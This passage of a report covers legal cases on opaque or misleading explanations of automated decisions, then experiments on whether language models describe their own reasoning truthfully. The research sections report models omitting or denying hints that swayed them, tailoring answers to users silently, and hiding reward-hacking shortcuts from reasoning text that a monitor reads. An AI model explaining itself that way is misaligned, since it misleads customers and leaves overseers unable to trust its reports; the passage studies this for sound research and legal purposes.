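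The scores also depended on one another, so a mistake about one teacher could change everyone else's result. Even a teacher who received all her own data could not have ruled out an error. The Vienna expert's list of other people's scores was meant to address a similar problem.

The judge allowed this claim to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, though he did not find that any score was wrong. He rejected some of the union's other claims. He thought the district could stop making such decisions with a secret method, so SAS did not have to give up its trade secrets. The two sides settled later in 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

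The Houston standard is the strictest in any of these cases because the teachers had to show only that they could not check the public employer's explanation, not that it was false. Private lenders and employers do not owe people this constitutional protection, and because the case settled, no trial or appeal tested the judge's reasoning.

### Fines in Berlin and Hamburg

In May 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank 300,000 euros for failing to explain why its algorithm had rejected a man's online credit card application. The man had a good credit score and a regular high income, so he asked the bank for its reasons. The bank described its scoring in general terms but would not say why it considered him a bad risk. The commissioner found that the bank had breached the GDPR's rules on transparency, access to information and automated decisions, because the man could not tell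 which data and factors had led to the rejection and so could not properly contest it.

Hamburg's authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros in September 2025 for similar conduct. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing. When they asked why, the company did not give them enough information. In both cases the authority reduced the fine because the company had cooperated.

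Both authorities issued these fines for saying too little, and neither accused the company of inventing a reason. The Berlin bank had not given the customer a specific reason that anyone could have checked against its algorithm. If it had instead answered him with a language model, and the model had produced a false explanation that he changed jobs too often, the answer would have been clear and personal. He might well have believed it if he had recently changed jobs. He would then have had little reason to complain, and the commissioner might never have heard of the case.

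## Consumer law on misleading statements about how a product works

The companies in Berlin and Hamburg paid fines because they said too little about decisions they had a duty to explain. Consumer law, by contrast, seldom forces a company to explain its software, but a company that chooses to describe how its software works must not mislead people. This rule can apply to a slogan, a help page, a "Why am I seeing this?" button or a chatbot's answer. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a regulator usually doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

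### The American test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. The FTC judges it from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

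The FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled. It looks at the overall impression a company's statements create, so literally true statements can be deceptive if they create a false belief that a missing fact would have corrected. Leaving out a fact is not deceptive merely because consumers would have liked to know it.

A company is not responsible for every odd reading of its words. The FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception quotes an older decision about people who think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one.

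This rule could help the lending app's applicant, who received an accurate list of factors that was misleading if read as advice on what to fix first. If a significant minority of reasonable applicants would read it that way, the lender could be liable under Section 5. The lender would no doubt reply that it had only listed reasons, as Regulation B allows.

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and usually presumes the same of claims about a product's purpose, cost or performance. A claim can also be material if it affects decisions people make after a purchase. In 1982, the FTC brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting oil filters, which could only have affected people who already had the car. By the same reasoning, a false account of why an app refused someone can be material if it changes what that person does next.

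Companies often add a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". According to the FTC, fine print and pro forma disclaimers may not correct a misleading message, because many people don't read them. A claim phrased as an opinion can also be deceptive if the company doesn't honestly hold that opinion, if it misstates the opinion's basis, or if consumers reasonably take the claim as a statement of fact.

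Individuals cannot sue under Section 5, but most states have similar laws that let them sue. The FTC has no power over banks and generally cannot fine a company for a first violation unless the company also broke a more specific rule.

### Evidence before the claim

American law also requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective advertising claim when they make it. Under a policy statement from the FTC (1984), making such a claim implies that the advertiser has that basis, so an advertisement without one is deceptive even if the claim turns out to be true. Evidence gathered afterwards may persuade the FTC to drop a case or seek a narrower order, but it does not remove the violation.

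How much evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that says "tests prove" a claim must have those tests. Companies must also have evidence for any claim that their words imply when reasonably read.

The rule covers advertising, such as a sales page promising that the app "always tells you the real reason." The lender would need evidence for that promise before publishing it. A message refusing a loan is not an advertisement, but the rule's reasoning arguably extends to it, since a customer who reads "we refused you because of X" will assume that the company has some way of knowing why.

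The FTC has applied the rule to AI. In 2025 it settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was 53 percent accurate on general text in independent testing. Workado had used an outside model trained only on academic writing and had no good evidence for the 98 percent claim.

### The European and British tests

Article 5 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) sets out a general ban on unfair commercial practices. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Misleading practices are the most important examples, and the Court of Justice held in *CHS Tour Services* (2013) that a regulator need not separately prove a lack of diligence for them.

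Article 6 covers misleading actions, in which a company gives false information or presents true information in a way likely to deceive the average consumer. The deception must concern something on a list that includes the product's main characteristics, how the company calculates the price and the company's motives. It must also be likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have made, such as whether to buy, pay for or keep a product. A decision not to act also counts.

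Article 7 covers omissions, including information that a company hides or phrases too obscurely to be useful. Since 2022 it has required sites that let consumers search offers from different sellers to disclose the main parameters that determine how results are ranked, and their relative importance. The sites need not publish their algorithms. The directive's blacklist separately prohibits search results that don't disclose payment for a higher position.

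Article 12 is the closest European equivalent to the American rule on evidence. It lets a court or authority require a company to prove its factual claims where the circumstances make that appropriate, and treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. The American rule requires a company to have evidence before it makes a claim, whereas Article 12 requires evidence only when a court or authority asks for it.

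The directive less clearly covers a reason given for refusing a loan. The applicant has bought nothing, and the lender could argue that its message was not connected with selling her anything. She could reply that the message affected whether and when she applied again. Her argument is stronger because the Court of Justice interprets "transactional decision" broadly enough to include deciding to enter a shop.

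In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 took effect on 6 April 2025 in place of the rules based on the directive. Section 226 covers false or misleading information about a product, a trader or anything else relevant to a transactional decision. Because the British wording has no closed list of subjects, it can cover an explanation of an automated decision more easily than the directive's. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, without going to court.

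### When intent matters

These laws generally do not require an intent to deceive, which matters because most invented explanations are not deliberate lies. Article 11 of the directive lets courts and authorities stop a misleading practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company had told one customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, so he paid two providers for a few days. The Court of Justice held that this was a misleading practice even though it was an accident, affected one person and cost him very little. It did not matter that he could have found the right date himself. A false explanation sent to one applicant could also be a misleading practice.

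A company's knowledge and care still matter in some cases. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if the seller knew or should have known that it was false, and it must prove knowledge to obtain some civil penalties. British law makes misleading consumers a crime even if the company did not intend to, but the company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. A customer who sues for damages may have to prove that the company was careless, depending on the country and the type of claim.

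### How a court established what Trivago's algorithm did

The most detailed judgment on a misdescribed algorithm comes from Australia, where the law on misleading conduct also applies regardless of intent. Trivago compares hotel prices from many booking sites. For each hotel, its website showed one offer in large green type, with space around it, and a few others in smaller type. In its television advertisements, Trivago promised "the ideal hotel for the best price". The booking sites paid Trivago a fee for each click on one of their offers, and they bid against each other on the size of that fee.

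The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago in the Federal Court of Australia over how its website presented offers from December 2016 to September 2019. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the judge asked what the website had conveyed to an ordinary consumer and then whether it was true. He found that the offer shown in green appeared to be the cheapest, or better than the others in some other way. To decide whether it was, he needed to know how the algorithm chose it.

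Each side called a computer scientist. The experts had descriptions of the algorithm and Trivago's data for three dates in four Australian cities. They wrote separate reports, then a joint one organised around nine questions, and gave evidence together in a closed courtroom to protect Trivago's commercial secrets. They agreed on the basic mechanism, in which the algorithm scored every offer, based mainly on the room price and the fee, and the highest-scoring offer became the green one.

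They also agreed on the results. In 66.8 percent of listings, the green offer was not the cheapest. The difference was often small, but in about one in nine listings the green offer cost over 10 percent more than the cheapest. When the algorithm chose a more expensive offer, a difference in the fee explained the choice better than any other factor.

The experts disagreed mainly about how much each factor mattered. The ACCC's expert, Bajanov, trained a second model to predict from the data which offer had won. The fee accounted for 53 to 59 percent of the importance in this model, and the room price for at most 1 percent. Trivago's expert, Parkes, changed one input at a time in the algorithm itself and checked whether the winner changed. The price ranked first by this method, at 46 to 60 percent, and the fee second, at 34 to 45 percent.

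Parkes used the flats in his own neighbourhood to explain the gap. They all cost about the same, because nobody would visit an overpriced one. A statistician who looked only at which flats people rented might conclude that natural light mattered and price didn't, when renters had already ruled out the expensive flats. Bajanov answered that the ACCC cared about which offer won, and that among offers with a real chance of winning, the fee usually determined which one did.

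The judge found that both methods were valid and that the experts had used them to answer different questions. He didn't have to choose between them because the fee was very significant even on Trivago's figures. A case would be much harder if the two methods led to opposite verdicts. If a company says that price is "the most important factor" in its ranking, whether that is true could depend entirely on which expert's question the court thinks consumers had in mind.

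Trivago also argued that its algorithm took quality into account. It had told the ACCC and the booking sites that one input measured how good a booking site's web page was for users. But no Trivago employee gave evidence, and neither expert could examine how the company calculated this input, so the judge refused to accept the description. He also rejected Parkes's theory that a high fee signalled a better offer, because nobody in court knew how booking sites set their bids. A company that relies on its own account of its software may therefore have to prove that account like any other fact.

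### Trivago's explanation of its own ranking

From October 2017, Trivago users who moved the cursor over an information button saw an explanation of the ranking. It listed several factors, including price and "the level of compensation provided by the booking sites". Both affected the ranking, but the Federal Court of Australia called the explanation opaque. It didn't state plainly that the booking sites paid Trivago or make clear how much the payments mattered, and the word "compensation" gave little idea of a fee for every click. Many users would never have seen the explanation.

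Trivago kept adding information. By October 2018 the button led to a page that described the green offer as one "which our Algorithm recommends as a great offer", as the Federal Court of Australia quoted it on appeal. The page disclosed, near the end of a paragraph, that Trivago took payments for clicks into account. In April 2019 Trivago added the label "How payments to us affect ranking". The court still found the site misleading up to September 2019 because the design kept presenting the green offer as the best one.

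The case is therefore useful for incomplete explanations. A list of true factors does not protect a company if the list buries an important one, or if the rest of the page gives people a different idea. But the judge focused mainly on the design of the page rather than the text behind the button, so the judgment doesn't establish what would follow from a bad explanation on an otherwise honest page.

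Trivago lost its appeal in 2020. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), a Federal Court of Australia judge ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. Users had clicked about 57 million times on green offers that were not the cheapest. The judge also prohibited Trivago from making the same claim about its green offers for five years unless it was true. The appeal ruling binds individual judges of the Federal Court but is only persuasive in courts abroad.

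### Companies that described AI they did not have

Regulators have found it much easier to act when the claimed technology did not exist. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed between 2019 and 2023 that it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, but it had never built an algorithm to do so. It admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making similar claims, and it paid $225,000 in the settlement. Global Predictions paid $175,000, partly for calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", a claim it could not support.

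Neither company admitted or denied the findings. Negligence is enough under the main provisions the SEC used, so it did not have to prove an intention to deceive. The SEC's marketing rule for advisers resembles the FTC's rule on evidence. An adviser may not state a material fact without a reasonable basis for believing it can substantiate the fact on demand.

In these cases the SEC only had to establish that the advertised system was missing, so no expert had to analyse a model. A lender that falsely advertised "an AI that reads your whole credit history" would be just as exposed to liability. If the lender's AI did read the whole history but misreported which part led to a refusal, the case would be more like Trivago, and proving it would take the same sort of expert analysis.

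The loan comparison site LendEDU said its rankings of student loans and other products were objective, but according to the FTC it sold the positions to lenders. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 in a 2020 settlement with the FTC. The FTC could presumably rely on contracts and emails showing what lenders had paid for, which are easier to read than a scoring formula.

The American cases have little weight as precedents. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) observed that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases on AI appears to have produced a decision on the merits from a court, the Commission or one of its administrative judges. Settlements show what the regulator considers unlawful, but they bind only the companies that sign them, and a company that contested a case could still win.

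### Who answers for what a chatbot says

A company might argue that its chatbot's mistakes are not the company's own statements. Air Canada made a version of this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died. He asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives, and its answer was that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page that the answer linked to, did not allow claims after the flight. Air Canada refused to pay.

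The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Moffatt had no reason to know one part of the site was more reliable than another, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

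The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss. A regulator acting under the consumer statutes does not have to show these. Neither the courts nor the tribunal itself has to follow the decision. Lawyers still cite it widely, mainly because its reasoning is simple and hard to fault: a company that puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers has chosen to speak through it.

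In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg, Germany, issued an interim injunction against xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Grok had posted on X that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact, which is funded mainly by donations. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement, and xAI risks a fine of up to €250,000 if it repeats the claim. The order concerned reputation, not consumer protection. It is provisional and binds only the two parties, and other courts need not follow it. The case is also unusually clear because xAI was publishing to everyone through Grok's public account, not answering one user in private.

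In May 2025, a trial court in the US state of Georgia dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement in an answer to a journalist. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong and on the fact that the journalist had not believed the answer. The ruling concerns defamation, not consumer law, and does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a warning may count for more when someone is testing a general chatbot than when a customer asks an airline about its own fares.

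The three cases concerned a fare rule, a charity's funding and an alleged crime, rather than a false explanation of a decision. In each case, the injured person could check the claim against documents, such as the airline policy that Moffatt could print out. A refused applicant has no such document to check the reason she was given.

### Official positions in 2026

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when its deception rules override state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The deadline was 11 March 2026, according to *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* (Tech Policy Press). The FTC missed it and published a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* in July 2026.

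According to the argument summarised in Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), AI companies have advertised, expressly or by implication, that their products try to give the best answer they can, and a company that secretly steers its model away from correct answers makes those claims false. The FTC (2026) was mainly concerned with steering for ideological purposes, and named Colorado's AI Act as a law that appears to force companies to do it. A summary of the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that complying with a state law would not excuse the deception, but that truthfully disclosing the model's aims might avoid it.

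The proposal is about answers, but its logic would also cover some explanations. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* notes that the proposal looks at undisclosed objectives, whereas earlier cases mostly concerned exaggerated abilities. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a kettle because the manufacturer pays for sales, but explains the recommendation by saying that the kettle has the best reviews. The assistant has an undisclosed objective, and the explanation helps to conceal it.

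In criticizing the proposal, the International Center for Law & Economics said it knew of no state AI law that prevents a company from also complying with the FTC Act, which undermines the claim that federal law overrides those state laws. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected that the government should not decide what is true. That objection is strong for disputed political questions but much weaker for a statement about why a company's own software did something, because that is a question of fact about a product.

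Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even a final statement would not bind courts. Before the proposal came out, TechFreedom argued that the FTC had no decided AI cases to summarise, whereas its 1983 letter had drawn on decided cases. The FTC's view of responsibility for AI agents seems firmer. In *A view from DC*, an October 2026 opinion piece, Zweifel-Keegan describes a company's liability under consumer protection law as extending to what its autonomous agents do.

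In guidance on AI agents from March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are as responsible for what an agent tells customers as they would be if an employee had said it, even if another company supplied the agent. The European Commission's main guidance on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive dates from December 2021, before most consumers had used a chatbot. In it, the Commission treats the directive as covering automated and personalised practices, but does not specifically address software that generates explanations of its own decisions.

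## Experiments on whether AI models describe their own reasoning truthfully

Researchers have two main ways to check a self-explanation when there is no document to compare it with. They add something to the model's input that influences its answer and see whether the model mentions it, or they look inside the model for signs of the reasoning it describes. They have found many false or incomplete explanations with both methods, though other experiments show that self-explanations contain some real information about the model's reasoning.

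### Planting a cause in the input

A planted-cause test starts with a question that a model has already answered, such as a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask it again with a hint toward a different option, for example a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the input changed. Researchers then check the model's explanation, which passes if it cites the remark as a reason for choosing C and fails if it gives only other reasons.

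*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines the score as the share of switched answers whose explanations credit the hint. An answer counts as switched if the model chose the hinted answer with the hint but not without it. If 200 answers switch and 50 of their explanations credit the hint, the score is 0.25. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a few answers may switch by chance. An explanation that leaves out the hint would then lower the score even though the hint had no effect. Turning the randomness off or repeating each question reduces this problem.

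The best-known early result comes from Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with two kinds of hint: the user suggested an answer, or the prompt began with worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The hints lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. One question asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without a hint, the model answered yes and explained that such shots are part of football. When the hint favoured no, it explained that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations of answers that followed a hint, and only one mentioned the hint.

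### Models that write out their reasoning

Later models write reasoning text before they answer, which might be expected to make their explanations more truthful. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They planted six types of hint:

- an answer suggested by a user or an expert
- an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier
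- a visual pattern marking the correct options
- an answer in the question's metadata
- an answer in the code that would grade the response
- a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer

When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning text mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent of the time for R1. For the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

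These models did much better than the ones Turpin and colleagues tested, but their reasoning text still usually left out the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models even denied seeing a hint they had clearly used.

A customer often sees only a model's final answer, which can omit influences that the reasoning text acknowledges. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). In 55.4 percent of them, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8 percent, neither did. The answer therefore acknowledged the hint in only about a third of cases. A lender that stores its model's reasoning text might well have evidence that contradicts its letters to applicants.

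### Measurements on current models

Hints of this kind are becoming less useful for testing. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test only works if the hint changes the model's answer, which seldom happens with stronger models. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning text was faithful.

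Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested a subtler influence on a model's answers, the user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board was about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model received material showing that the user was liberal or conservative. Sometimes a plain summary gave the preference, and sometimes the model had to infer it from emails or browsing history. The material came in the user's message or through a tool, which is software that a model calls to fetch data. When an answer matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning text included a decision to tailor the answer to that preference.

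All 15 open-weight models stated this less often when the material came through a tool than when it came in the message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All of them also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. This is a bad sign for the lending app, since a model that reads applications would typically fetch bank records through a tool and receive them in raw form. But the result may not carry over to lending, because the experiment used political leanings rather than payment histories, and a model may have picked up a habit of not mentioning that it is pleasing the user.

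The exact rates are also somewhat uncertain. Answers matched the planted preference only about half the time, and some of those matches may have been coincidence. A language model judged whether each reasoning text disclosed the decision, and when Gema and colleagues used a second judge from another company, the measured disclosure rate was higher for every model. The pattern across conditions was the same with both judges, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

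Most of the evidence on the newest commercial models comes from their developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, wrote less faithful reasoning text than a previous model in some scenarios, and it can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra is substantially better than its predecessors at controlling what its reasoning text contains. A model probably needs this ability to hide something deliberately, though it may never use it that way. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less in its more powerful models.

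The three companies measure different things, and none publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, so their figures do not show which company's models describe their reasoning most truthfully.

### What a missing mention proves

An explanation that leaves out a hint can still contain true statements. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint, which is a fair objection to treating the test's score as a rate of lying. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a good argument for it. The model's explanation would then omit the hint but give an argument that did contribute to its answer. The objection is weaker for the explanation about Wayne Rooney, because the model interpreted the same phrase in opposite ways depending on which answer the hint favoured.

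An explanation can mention the hint and still be unfaithful. Gema and colleagues note that a model can mention a user's preference once and then argue for it throughout, without stating that it is tailoring the answer. Such an explanation would pass the usual test, which looks for a mention of the hint, but would mislead the reader about why the model took that side.

Tests that use planted hints also miss some kinds of unfaithful reasoning text. According to Davies and Bearman, they mainly catch a model that settles on an answer and then makes up a justification. A model may instead need to write some text to work out the answer, even though the text does not describe the calculation. To detect this, researchers change or delete parts of the text and see whether the answer changes as it should. A model could also hide information in its choice of words. Researchers check for this by rewording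 the text without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse at the task, it was relying partly on the exact wording.

The paper on the removal-based method takes the more practical approach of changing what the model relies on. It proves that such a method can achieve a perfect score on the planted-hint test if the model always gives the same output for the same input and a second model correctly judges whether each explanation credits the hint. A lender could apply the idea by deleting everything in an applicant's file that the explanation did not mention and rerunning the model. If the model still refused her, the new refusal could not have depended on the deleted facts. The decision would then fit the explanation, but the deletion might also remove information in her favour.

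### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of an answer directly with the computation that produced it. A language model turns text into large sets of numbers and transforms them in many steps. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "Texas" or "smallness". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers linked such patterns into pathways from a prompt to an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

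A model can contain a pattern without using it, so the researchers also tested what happened when they changed one. They asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found a pattern for Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which showed that the model had been using Texas as an intermediate step.

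They then examined how the model adds 36 and 59. It used two pathways in parallel, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit exactly. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. That method works, but the model had not used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, and separately developed its own way of doing it.

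In this example, no one gave the model a misleading hint or any reason to hide its method. Both the answer and the explanation would satisfy a maths teacher, so nobody could have found the error by reading them. A model that learned to explain refusals from past refusal letters could misdescribe its reasoning in the same way.

The researchers found clearer cases of made-up reasoning on harder problems. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model's written explanation sometimes included a calculation that they found no evidence of inside the model. When they gave a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it to produce steps that would lead to that answer. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the internal steps matched the written ones.

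The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, so not finding a trace is weaker evidence than finding one. Some of what it shows may also come from the tools rather than the model. In 2025, an expert needed a few hours to understand the pathways for a prompt of a few dozen words. The examples prove that a sincere-sounding self-explanation can be false, but there are too few of them to show how often this happens.

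### When training hides the reasoning

Training can unintentionally make reasoning text less truthful. Chen and colleagues trained a model on tasks that contained a planted shortcut, a way to earn a high score without solving the problem. The model learned to use the shortcut almost every time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned the shortcut in its reasoning text less than 2 percent of the time.

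Google found a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning text, which discouraged the model from writing about shortcuts as well as from taking them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning text over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

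The 61 percent refers to how often certain terms appeared, so it does not mean that the model admitted to 61 percent fewer shortcuts. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the rise in signs of them. It would have hidden about 11 at first and 46 later, and openly discussed 89 at first and 80 later.

In a comparable run, Google hid the model's reasoning text from the part of the system that graded the model, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and did not produce a released model, so the percentages may not carry over to products. But the same thing could easily happen elsewhere. If a lender trained its model never to write about postcodes, the model might stop mentioning them but continue to use them. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why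 Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Evidence that self-explanations help

A self-explanation can be unreliable and still be informative. Mayne and colleagues tested this by checking whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do next. In one of their examples, a model assesses whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts, once without the explanation and once with it, how the first will assess a similar patient who differs in age, for instance. If the explanation correctly describes how the first model decides, predictions made with it should be right more often.

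The researchers measured what share of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

*share of possible improvement = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*

If the predictor is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 percent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was between 11 and 37 percent. The 7,000 pairs of cases covered health, business and ethics, among them predictions of people's incomes and of which employees would leave their jobs.

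A sensible explanation might help the predictor even if it had nothing to do with the model's actual decision. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations helped more in all five families of models, even when the replacements came from stronger models, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. However, the advantage was only 2 to 4 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, self-explanations gave 35.9 percent of the possible improvement, and other models' explanations gave 31.7 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that an outsider could have supplied without access to the decision.

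Between 5 and 15 percent of the self-explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered into the men, although its stated principle did not involve sex. This pattern did not hold in the income predictions, where misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age.

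Models can also give counterfactual explanations of their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit the input to change their own prediction, then tested whether the edit worked. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues, using a different measure, found no clear link between size and faithfulness among commercial models, so a lender should not assume that a bigger model will explain its decisions more faithfully.

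### Training models to report on themselves

Other researchers have tried to teach models to describe themselves accurately. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that the models could not have guessed. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between options of one kind, such as flats, holidays or loans, and gave each character random weights for five attributes. Macbeth, who was buying a flat, might care a lot about high ceilings or dislike them. The models saw examples of the characters' choices but never the weights.

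The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing for a character. The reported weights had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights that best explained the models' choices, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The original models, which had not learned these preferences, did barely better than chance. After training on examples of accurate reports, the correlation rose to about 0.75 for characters not in those examples. The training also improved reports about preferences the models already had.

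This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who wants a language model to explain credit decisions, because the weights resemble those in a scoring model. But it falls well short of showing that a model can write a reliable refusal letter. A correlation of 0.75 leaves over 40 percent of the variation in the weights unexplained. The models also described how they generally make a kind of choice, not why they had made a particular one. A model could correctly report that it gives late payments a lot of weight and still be wrong about why it refused a particular application.

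In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe internal patterns, predict the effect of changing them, and predict what would happen if part of the input, such as a hint, were missing. In describing the internal patterns of Llama 3.1 8B, a trained copy of that model scored 76 out of 100, a similar-sized model from another company scored 70, and a Llama model almost nine times larger scored 64 to 74, depending on the set-up. An existing method that relied on an untrained copy scored 40, so the ability to describe these patterns may be largely absent without specific training.

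The training examples in this experiment came from other techniques for analysing models, so the descriptions can repeat any errors in those techniques. The explaining copy also changed during training while the original stayed the same, so strictly speaking, one model was describing another, closely related model.

*Position* (2026), a review of this research, distinguishes broad statements a model makes about itself, such as "I am honest", from statements about how its behaviour would differ between two specific inputs. A company that wants to check its model's explanations would do better to train the model to make the second kind, because the company can test each statement by running both inputs.

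### How people compare

People also misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

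This is a planted-cause experiment on people, with a similar weakness. The effect of position shows up only across many shoppers. Each shopper saw one arrangement and could not know what she would have chosen in another. It is understandable that she didn't mention position, but when she denied its effect, she was still confidently claiming something she did not know.

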